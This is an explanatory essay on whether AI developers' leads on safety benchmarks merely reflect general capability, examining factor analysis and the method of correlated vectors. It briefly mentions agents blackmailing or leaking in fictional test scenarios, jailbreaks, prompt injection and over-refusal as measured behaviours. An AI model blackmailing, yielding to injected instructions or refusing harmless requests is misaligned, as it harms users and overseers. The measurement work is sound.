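# Do gaps in AI safety-benchmark scores reduce to general capability? The method of correlated vectors and its spurious results

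## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers and outside evaluators score models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks meant to measure how safely a model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. They also score the same models on capability benchmarks, which cover subjects like science, mathematics and programming. Models with high capability scores often have high safety scores too, so a lead in safety may only reflect greater general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances.

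Psychologists have faced a similar question. When two groups of people differ on many mental tests, the differences might all reflect one general ability, called g, or they might come from many narrower sources. The method of correlated vectors was an attempt to find out which. It measures how strongly each test is related to g and how far apart the two groups' average scores are on that test, then correlates the two measures across tests. The method can be applied to AI models with almost no change, but it has the same faults there.

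Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, published scores that show how the question comes up. Their panel has eighteen models from 2024 and 2025 with results on three safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model labels stored records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe; specificity is the share of harmless records it labels harmless, and balanced accuracy averages its success on harmless and harmful records. InjecAgent measures resistance to malicious instructions planted in the data an agent reads. AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, serves as a rough gauge of capability. Splitting the panel into OpenAI's six models and the twelve from seven other developers gives these averages, with the gaps worked out before rounding:

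| Score (higher is safer or better) | OpenAI (6) | Others (12) | Raw gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.74 | 0.56 | +0.19 | +0.71 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.73 | 0.67 | +0.06 | +0.62 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.89 | 0.63 | +0.26 | +1.34 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| GPQA, percent correct | 58.8 | 44.3 | +14.5 | +1.17 |

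The last column shows each raw difference divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. From here on, "gap" means this standardised figure unless raw points are stated. OpenAI's models lead on three of the four safety scores and lead on GPQA by more than a standard deviation. Their safety lead could therefore reflect only greater capability.

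### What "only capability" could mean

That conclusion has at least three readings, which imply different results for an experiment that would be hard to run. The experiment would raise one model's general capability while leaving its safety training, its developer's policies and any filters around it unchanged, then measure how its safety score and its conduct respond.

On the content reading, the benchmark's items test knowledge or reasoning, whatever the benchmark is called. A model's score rises because it answers more items correctly, but its behaviour outside the test may not change. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, fits this reading. Across some two dozen chat models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between ETHICS scores and general capability. For a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user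 prefers, the correlation was −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability and that tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without computing the correlation.

A benchmark's content can also lower the safety scores of more capable models. AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the eighteen models in the panel above, Llama-3.1-8B scores as the safest on AgentHarm. It has the second-lowest GPQA score, and it may have refused the tasks or tried them and failed. If failure explains its safety score, a more capable version that was equally willing to do harm would score as less safe.

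On the causal reading, capability itself produces safer behaviour. A model that better understands instructions and foresees consequences should cause fewer accidents, so both its score and its conduct improve in the imagined experiment. Ren and colleagues come close to this reading when they say their correlations suggest that improving general capabilities alone can raise performance on many safety benchmarks. But the models they compared differ in much besides capability, so a correlation among them cannot show what raising capability alone would do.

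Comparing models from one developer is closer to the experiment. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's everyday lives, includes several such pairs. Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 on the benchmark's own Capability measure but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini-3-Flash on Capability and 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. These results are poor support for the causal reading, at least on that benchmark, though models from one developer can also differ in their safety training.

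On the developer reading, safety scores rise with capability because the companies that build capable models also do more safety training. Raising capability alone would change neither a model's score nor its conduct, even though capability and safety scores are correlated across existing models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in its top tier and suggested that the companies' differing priorities and histories may explain the ranking. This evidence is weak because, with ten evaluations per model, no single model differed significantly from the rest, although the highest and lowest averages were 34 points apart.

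Wang and colleagues provide firmer numbers from a larger panel of 41 models by twelve developers. They used two safety outcomes: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Within single developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for the first outcome and +0.26 for jailbreaks, and its sign varied between companies. Developers still differed after adjustment for capability, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). Each developer contributes only a few models, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect within a company under the developer reading, and it is hard to reconcile with a strong causal effect.

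A newer comparison shows that models can differ in safety while scoring almost the same on a capability test. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a Chinese model with American ones. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA's hardest subset and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, yet GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological queries at a much higher rate than the American models did. The two models' capabilities did differ on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure capability and left them on to measure safety. Part of the safety gap may therefore come from software around the model, which a developer can add or remove without changing the model's capability.

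The three readings can all be partly true, in proportions that vary by benchmark. The content and causal readings predict the same rise in scores, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by looking at behavior that the benchmark does not cover. A company that trusted the causal reading might cut its safety work and rely on scale to make its models safe. If the developer reading were true, the company would be cutting the work that had produced its good scores.

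### The one-factor model

To be tested, the claim must be stated in a form that data could contradict. In statistics, a factor is a single dimension that summarises how models differ across many benchmarks. The general capability factor is the dimension that best summarises their differences on capability benchmarks, and a model's estimated position on it is its capability score. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores correlate with the factor.

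Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity in test scores from g as a capacity that would explain why the scores correlate. Reading g as a cause requires such a capacity, and extracting a factor from a table of scores does not show that one exists. Krakauer also points out that AI models are an unusual population. Each is built to improve on earlier ones, they train on overlapping text, and companies optimise for benchmarks they know. Early models do badly across benchmarks and later ones do well, which inflates the correlations from which the factor is extracted.

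The simplest model with one factor is:

score = intercept + loading × factor + specific part

The intercept is the expected score of a model at zero on the factor. The loading, in this equation, is the number of points a benchmark's score rises for each unit of the factor. The specific part is the rest of the score, which comes from skills or training that matter only for this benchmark and from chance.

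Now take two groups, A and B. Suppose that each benchmark has the same intercept and the same loading in both groups, and that the specific parts average zero in both. Taking the mean of the equation in each group and subtracting, the intercepts cancel and the specific parts vanish:

raw gap = loading × (mean factor in A − mean factor in B)

The bracket, which is group A's lead on the factor, is the same for every benchmark. If that lead is one unit and three benchmarks have loadings of 20, 10 and 5 points, the raw gaps must be 20, 10 and 5 points. If it is half a unit, they must be 10, 5 and 2.5. Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts (2004), in *Two failures of Spearman’s hypothesis*, derive the same result for a more elaborate model of human tests, in which g acts through narrower abilities. When the groups differ only on g, the gaps are an exact multiple of the loadings, so the correlation between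 the two is 1.

If the groups have equal spread, the gaps remain proportional to the loadings after standardising. If we measure the factor in units of its standard deviation within groups, and divide both sides of the equation by the benchmark's standard deviation within groups, the left side becomes the standardised gap. The loading becomes the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, which is how researchers usually report it.

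If the groups also differ in something else, each benchmark gets a remainder of its own:

raw gap = loading × (difference on the factor) + remainder

The remainder includes any group difference in the intercept or the specific part. It might come from extra training against one type of attack, or from a grader that favours one company's style of refusal. "The gap is only capability" means exactly that the remainder is zero on every benchmark. This requires measurement invariance, the condition that models of equal capability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. The equation does not explain why a benchmark has the loading it has, so it is compatible with both the content and causal readings. If companies' safety training produces the gap, some remainders will usually be nonzero, unless that training happens to raise benchmark scores in proportion to their loadings.

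The scores from the opening table do not fit the one-factor account well. OpenAI's models are ahead on GPQA and behind on AgentHarm, so a single capability factor would need a negative loading on AgentHarm, which is possible given how that benchmark counts failed attempts. The two R-Judge scores are harder to fit. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and specificity at only 0.16. If we use these correlations as loadings, the standardised gap in balanced accuracy should be more than four times the gap in specificity, but the actual gaps are 0.62 and 0.71 respectively. This is far from a refutation, because two rank correlations with a single exam are a crude substitute for loadings and eighteen models is a small sample.

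### Across models and across benchmarks

Two different correlations go by similar descriptions in this field. The capability correlation, which Ren and colleagues introduced, takes one safety benchmark and asks whether more capable models score higher on it. The vector correlation, which is the number the method of correlated vectors produces, takes two groups and asks whether the gaps between them are larger on benchmarks with larger loadings. An invented example with four models and three benchmarks shows how far apart the answers can be:

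| | Group | Capability score | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | A | 2 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Model Q | A | 1 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Model R | B | 1 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Model S | B | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Loading (points per unit, within groups) | | | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Raw gap, A minus B | | | 10 | 15 | 20 |

A capability correlation compares the capability column with one benchmark's column across the four models. It is 0.95 for X, 0.98 for Y and 0.86 for Z, so every benchmark follows capability closely. The vector correlation compares the bottom two rows across the three benchmarks and is −0.98. Group A is one unit ahead in capability, which by itself would give gaps of 20, 10 and 5 points. The other contributions of −10, +5 and +15 points reverse the order of the gaps.

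Someone who saw only the capability correlations might well attribute the whole gap to capability, although three quarters of the gap on benchmark Z has another source. The vector correlation also has a sample size of only three. Adding a hundred models would make each capability correlation more precise and the loadings and gaps more stable, but it would not increase that sample size.

### Where the second correlation came from

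The idea of comparing gaps with loadings goes back to a passing remark in Spearman's *The Abilities of Man* (1927). Spearman described a study in which S. L. Pressey and Teter gave ten tests to 120 Black American children aged 10 to 14 and compared the results with those of 2,000 white children. The Black children scored lower on all ten, and the difference was largest on the tests "most saturated with g", which in current terms had the highest loadings. Spearman reported the objection that children with equal schooling may still have had very unequal education at home. He called the indications of an inherited cause "hardly decisive" and considered any racial differences very small compared with those between individuals of the same race.

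In 1985 the American psychologist Arthur Jensen turned the remark into a formal claim about Black–White differences in US test scores, named it Spearman's hypothesis, and devised the method of correlated vectors to test it. In the strong form of the hypothesis, as Dolan and colleagues set it out, the size of the group difference on a test depends solely on the test's g loading. In the weak form it depends mainly on the loading, and the groups may also differ in narrower abilities. In the notation above, every remainder is zero under the strong form, while the remainders can be small under the weak form. Because the weak form doesn't specify how small, it is much harder to refute. Jensen came to regard the weak form as an empirical fact, based on his vector correlations.

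Jensen's 1985 paper appeared with 29 comments from other experts, and the argument has continued since. Much of the scientific criticism is that the method computes one correlation and doesn't test the hypothesis against rival explanations of the same gaps. The dispute is also political, because some writers have taken the hypothesis as evidence of innate racial differences in intelligence and people have used it to justify racist theories. There is a strong scientific consensus against inferring innate differences, and a vector correlation is not evidence either way. If unequal schooling affected performance most on complex tasks, it would leave the largest gaps on the tests with the highest loadings, and so would any other cause that acted in the same way.

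## Extracting a general factor from capability and safety benchmarks

The capability correlation and the vector correlation both need a general factor. Analysts cannot observe this factor directly, so they estimate it from a table of benchmark scores, and their choices can change the loadings. The resulting differences are moderate for capability benchmarks, but for safety benchmarks the choices can determine what the factor measures.

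### From a table of scores to a capability score

The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average model in the table. The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for twelve benchmarks.

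Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights summing to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for each model is that model's score. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and a component with an eigenvalue of 9 captures 75% of it. Multiplying a benchmark's weight by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the component.

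Ren and colleagues built their capability score this way in 2024, from twelve benchmarks of commonsense, academic knowledge, logic and mathematics. They used no safety benchmarks in the extraction. They analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. (Base models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.) The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The chat-model scores they report range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

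The first component's 70.8% share of variance mostly reflects how strongly the benchmarks correlate on average, and it doesn't explain why they correlate. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + (b − 1) × r. The average correlation between capability benchmarks in the chat-model analysis was 0.675. With twelve benchmarks, the formula gives 8.4, or 70% of the total, almost exactly the published share.

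That construction is hard to extend to current models because, as Krakauer points out, recent models lack results on early benchmarks like HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and early models lack results on newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that models with different sets of results can be compared. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. But the approach assumes that capability has a single dimension, so the index is not evidence that it does.

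### Components and factors

A component reflects all the variation in the benchmark scores, including variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effects of its answer format or mislabelled questions. Factor analysis tries to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes component analysis as a factor model in which every benchmark-specific error is zero.

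A small invented example shows what difference this makes. Suppose that benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. If one factor accounts for all three correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 leaves the square of A's loading, which is 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9. B's loading is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The first principal component of the same correlations has an eigenvalue of 2.28 and gives different figures:

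| | A | B | C | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component loading | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 76% |
| Factor loading | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Weight in the component score | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | |
| Weight in the factor score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.17 | |

The component seems to explain more because it includes variance specific to each benchmark as if it were shared. Its loadings imply correlations that are too high. For B and C, they imply 0.88 × 0.83 = 0.73, but the actual correlation is 0.56. The component loadings also differ less from one another than the factor loadings do, which matters because the method of correlated vectors depends entirely on differences in loadings between benchmarks.

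The two kinds of score can also put models in a different order. Suppose model M has standardised scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on the three benchmarks, and model N has 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. N has the higher component score, 2.00 to M's 1.76. But M has the higher factor score, 1.25 to N's 0.97, because the factor score depends mostly on A, the benchmark with the least specific variance. With a dozen strongly correlated benchmarks, such reversals should be rare.

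The practical advantage of factor models for AI benchmarks is still uncertain. Kearns predicted AI models' results on tasks left out of the analysis, using either principal components or a factor model that also included model size. The factor model had a lower average error (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant.

### How many factors to keep

Three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly, so the example above did not test the one-factor model. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to reproduce them all. Analysts then need a rule for deciding when to add another factor.

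Analysts usually decide how many factors to keep by parallel analysis. They generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this rule to the results of 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor met the rule.

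The comparison with random data is necessary because even a table of pure noise has a first component. In a rank-based analysis of Wang and colleagues' small panel, the first component explained 40.8% of the variance, but parallel analysis kept no factors. Kaiser's rule, which is older and usually keeps more factors, retains every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, and by convention values below 0.06 indicate close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and values above 0.95 are considered good.

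If the analyst keeps more than one factor, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. The analyst picks one by rotation, usually looking for a solution in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. Rotation spreads the shared variance over the factors, so the first factor need not be a general one. When Zhu predicted results on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other benchmarks, a simple average explained 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, three factors together explained 81%, and the first of those factors alone explained 11%.

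### One capability factor or several

Recent analyses disagree about how many factors are needed to explain scores on capability benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports a single factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers the widest set of benchmarks, finds eight by Zhu's count.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Factors kept | Size of the first |
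|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 1 | 79% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | 8 | |

Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. The eight-factor result relies on Kaiser's rule and a target for total variance explained, which are easier to satisfy than parallel analysis. Kearns used parallel analysis, but with thousands of models it can detect factors too small to detect with 96 models. The table's analyses of ten and twelve benchmarks both use scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm a single factor.

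The size of the general factor also depends on how the scores are scaled. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for this, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. A similar transformation of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two datasets differ in almost every respect, but the first factor's share can't be treated as a fixed property of AI models.

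There are also signs of smaller dimensions beneath the first. The three factors in Zhu's analysis predicted held-out scores better than a single average did, even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor. The gain was small, and the average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and another of borderline significance, on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. Krakauer finds that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. Those figures come from eight and four models respectively, so they are only weak evidence that newer models have become more specialised.

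The smaller dimensions are harder to identify because they do not follow the usual category labels. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers meant to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and compared how the benchmarks ranked 53 models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Of the four capability concepts, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

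One factor is therefore a reasonable summary of capability. It leaves out some real structure, but most models would probably rank in a similar order on another broad set of capability benchmarks.

### What a large first factor can come from

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 that a general factor can appear without any single general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent causes, which he called bonds, including pieces of information, practised skills and habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap. Tredoux (2025) sets out the algebra in a commentary on Thomson's dispute with Spearman.

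Suppose there are N equally important bonds, and two tests use the fractions p and q of them. On average they share p × q × N bonds. Each score is a sum of independent bonds, so its variance grows with the number of bonds it uses, p × N or q × N. Dividing the shared number by the square root of the product of those two variances gives the correlation:

correlation = √p × √q

This is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as the one-factor model predicts. The square roots correspond to the loadings.

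Suppose the invented benchmarks A, B and C use 810, 640 and 490 of 1,000 bonds. A and B then share about 518 and correlate at 518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72. The other correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, as before, so factor analysis returns the same loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, even though no single ability produced the correlations.

Tredoux objects that Thomson was wrong to attribute this result to chance alone. The model assumes bonds that can help with any test, which in Tredoux's view are general intelligence divided into small parts. It also assumes how many bonds each test uses, which determines the loadings. Both objections seem fair, but a large factor still does not imply a single cause, because Thomson's model and a single common cause predict the same correlations.

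Bonds can also predict the same gaps. If one group of models is better by 0.02 standard deviations on each of the 1,000 bonds, its lead is 0.02 × √810 = 0.57 on A, 0.51 on B and 0.44 on C, in exact proportion to the loadings. The vector correlation would be 1, even though a thousand tiny differences caused the gaps. For AI models, these differences might be in separate facts or skills that one developer's larger training set happened to cover.

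The choice of models can also enlarge the first factor. Krakauer warned that mixing early and late models can do this. For example, coding and law scores might be unrelated within each of two generations of models, while the newer generation scores three standard deviations higher on both. In a pool with equal numbers from each generation, the two benchmarks would correlate at 0.69, slightly more than the average among Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks. Real collections of models cover a very wide range of sizes, and those in Kearns's analysis run from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters.

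Two analyses tried to remove these influences. Kearns subtracted from each score the part that model size predicts, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu did the same with release date, which alone accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor. The factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true change could have been zero. After each adjustment, the benchmarks still had a good deal in common.

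Adjusting for release date or model size may not be right for the question about safety gaps. Newer and larger models are more capable, so the adjustment also removes some of the capability that an evaluator wants to account for. An adjusted factor shows how models of similar size or age differ, while an unadjusted one also includes the general progress of the field. An evaluator comparing two companies' current models probably needs the adjusted factor, and should extract it from models released at about the same time.

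### Safety benchmarks do not share one factor

The same procedure gives a very different result when the columns are safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark using item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of passing an item to the test-taker's ability and the item's characteristics. They oriented the estimates so that higher meant better by each benchmark's own standard, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting 134-by-8 table.

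One factor explained 47% of the variance but fit the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the conventional limit. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, below the usual threshold. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. One version of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two, and the RMSEA did not indicate close fit for any number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the three-factor solution but treat only the finding of at least two dimensions as robust.

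The first factor, called refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The first three reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and each correlated at around −0.7 with those on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses more requests of every kind does better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so the factor seems to measure how readily a model refuses rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

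The other two factors are harder to interpret. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, with Health-ORSC, which covers health questions. This factor has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

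The grouping also matches how the benchmarks are scored. A language model judges the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. Both contextual-harm benchmarks use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. The two truthfulness benchmarks use other kinds of automatic scorer. Content and scoring method overlap too closely in this set for factor analysis to separate them, so some of the structure may come from the scorers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise patterns of loadings and are not necessarily validated concepts.

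To check that the two-stage procedure had not created the pattern, they also fitted statistical models directly to about 5,000 individual items, and again clearly rejected a single dimension. Adding a second dimension improved the prediction of unseen models' answers most, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include no capability benchmarks in their analysis and do not compare the three factors with a capability score, so any of the factors could rise with capability, fall with it or be unrelated to it.

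### Labels, formats and a bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues collected results on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, 39 of which measured safety. They dropped eight because of ceiling effects or unreliable scoring of answer formats, then tested whether the remaining 48 ranked models in the same order as other benchmarks for the same concept. Capability benchmarks usually did, but correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative.

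They reached a similar result with individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted models' answers first from a single ability shared by both benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal. This agrees with the opposition between refusal and over-refusal that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found with a different set of models and benchmarks.

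When safety benchmarks with the same label agree only weakly, the label is a poor reason to expect similar loadings on the general factor. The benchmarks may still be well made. Bias, for example, may consist of several separate tendencies, and two good tests of different tendencies need not agree.

Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had more in common with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. In one item from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias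 benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

When Desai and colleagues used scoring format and the concept each benchmark is labeled as measuring to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate, a shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept. The effect of a shared concept disappeared when they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks judged by a language model and all others. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests in which models write their own answers.

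Desai and colleagues did not remove the dimension of general ability before making these comparisons between concepts, and they suggest that future work should. If all capability benchmarks rise together because newer models are better at everything, reasoning and knowledge will look alike even if they are distinct skills. However, their main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so a difference between those two periods is unlikely to fully explain them.

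### Which loading should a safety benchmark have?

The method of correlated vectors uses one loading per benchmark, but a safety benchmark has at least three candidate loadings, which can differ in sign as well as size.

An analyst could extract the first factor from the safety benchmarks alone. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' item-level analysis with a single dimension, the loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Two companies could have equally capable models, but one might train its models to refuse more, raising them by one standard deviation on this factor. If nothing else differs, the gaps will be 0.92, 0.90 and −0.64, and the vector correlation will be 1. An analyst who had named the factor "general" would conclude that general capability explains the whole gap, though it explains none of it.

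Another option is to put capability and safety benchmarks into the same analysis. The result then depends on how many of each kind the analyst includes, and on whether some are near-copies. For example, suppose a fourth benchmark joins the three invented ones. It correlates with A and B exactly as C does, and with C at 0.89, the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Adding it raises C's component loading from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowers A's from 0.90 to 0.86. C now has a higher loading than A, although its correlations with A and B haven't changed. Factor analysis with a single factor errs in the same direction, giving loadings of 0.79 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.88 for C. However, the analyst can detect the problem, because those loadings imply a correlation of 0.56 between A and B, well below the actual 0.72.

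The safest choice is to extract the factor from capability benchmarks alone, as Ren and colleagues did, and to use each safety benchmark's correlation with the resulting capability score as its loading. The factor then means the same thing whichever safety benchmarks are studied, and even a low or negative loading gives a definite prediction for the gap. When comparing two groups, the analyst should compute these loadings within the groups, because a difference between the groups would otherwise affect both the loadings and the gaps.

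Even then, the loadings must vary enough to be useful. In Krakauer's analysis of five capability benchmarks, all the loadings are between about 0.93 and 0.98. With 19 models, differences that small are mostly noise, so any correlation between them and a list of gaps would be mostly noise too. The stronger the general factor, the less the loadings of capability benchmarks tend to vary. Adding safety benchmarks widens the range, but most of the variation then comes from the benchmarks whose loadings are least certain. An analyst can check how much this matters by repeating the extraction with a different set of capability benchmarks. If the order of the safety benchmarks' loadings changes, the vector correlation can change too, and the gaps cannot be used to determine which order is right.

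## Correlating each safety benchmark with capability across models

Once each model has a capability score, an analyst can correlate those scores with the models' scores on any safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 for about thirty safety benchmarks and urged the creators of new ones to publish the correlation. It shows whether more capable models tend to score as safer, but not why, and it can change a good deal with the scoring rule and the choice of models.

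### How the test works

The analyst first orients every safety score so that higher means safer. Researchers usually report the share of attacks on a model that succeed, so Ren and colleagues used the share that fail. They also inverted accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so that a model with fewer correct answers scores as safer.

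The next step is to compute a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Suppose four models, listed from least to most capable, score 40, 90, 55 and 95 on a safety benchmark. Their safety ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and their capability ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is:

1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

An analyst who uses ranks doesn't have to assume that safety rises in a straight line with capability, and one extreme model can't dominate the result. But ranks leave out the size of the differences. Scores of 70.1, 70.3, 70.2 and 70.4 would also give a correlation of 0.8, although the four models score almost the same. So Ren and colleagues also considered the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises. They thought a benchmark was most open to misuse when both the correlation and the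 slope were high.

They repeated the test using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, instead of the capability score. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) where developers had not published it. The results were mostly similar. Among base models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.97 with compute, so the score was nearly a measure of scale.

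### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues compare each safety benchmark's correlation with capability to 0.675, the average correlation between their capability benchmarks. They consider a safety benchmark with a similar correlation not very distinct from capability. They also cite the correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. They call any correlation below 0.40 low.

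The 0.675 yardstick is somewhat too easy to reach, because it describes pairs of benchmarks, while the test compares one benchmark with a score built from twelve. Combining twelve benchmarks cancels much of what is specific to each. If a thirteenth capability benchmark had a correlation of 0.675 with each of the twelve, its correlation with their sum would be:

12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) = 0.81

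A safety benchmark at 0.675 therefore follows capability less closely than an ordinary capability benchmark would. One at 0.81 follows it about as closely.

### Why measure at all

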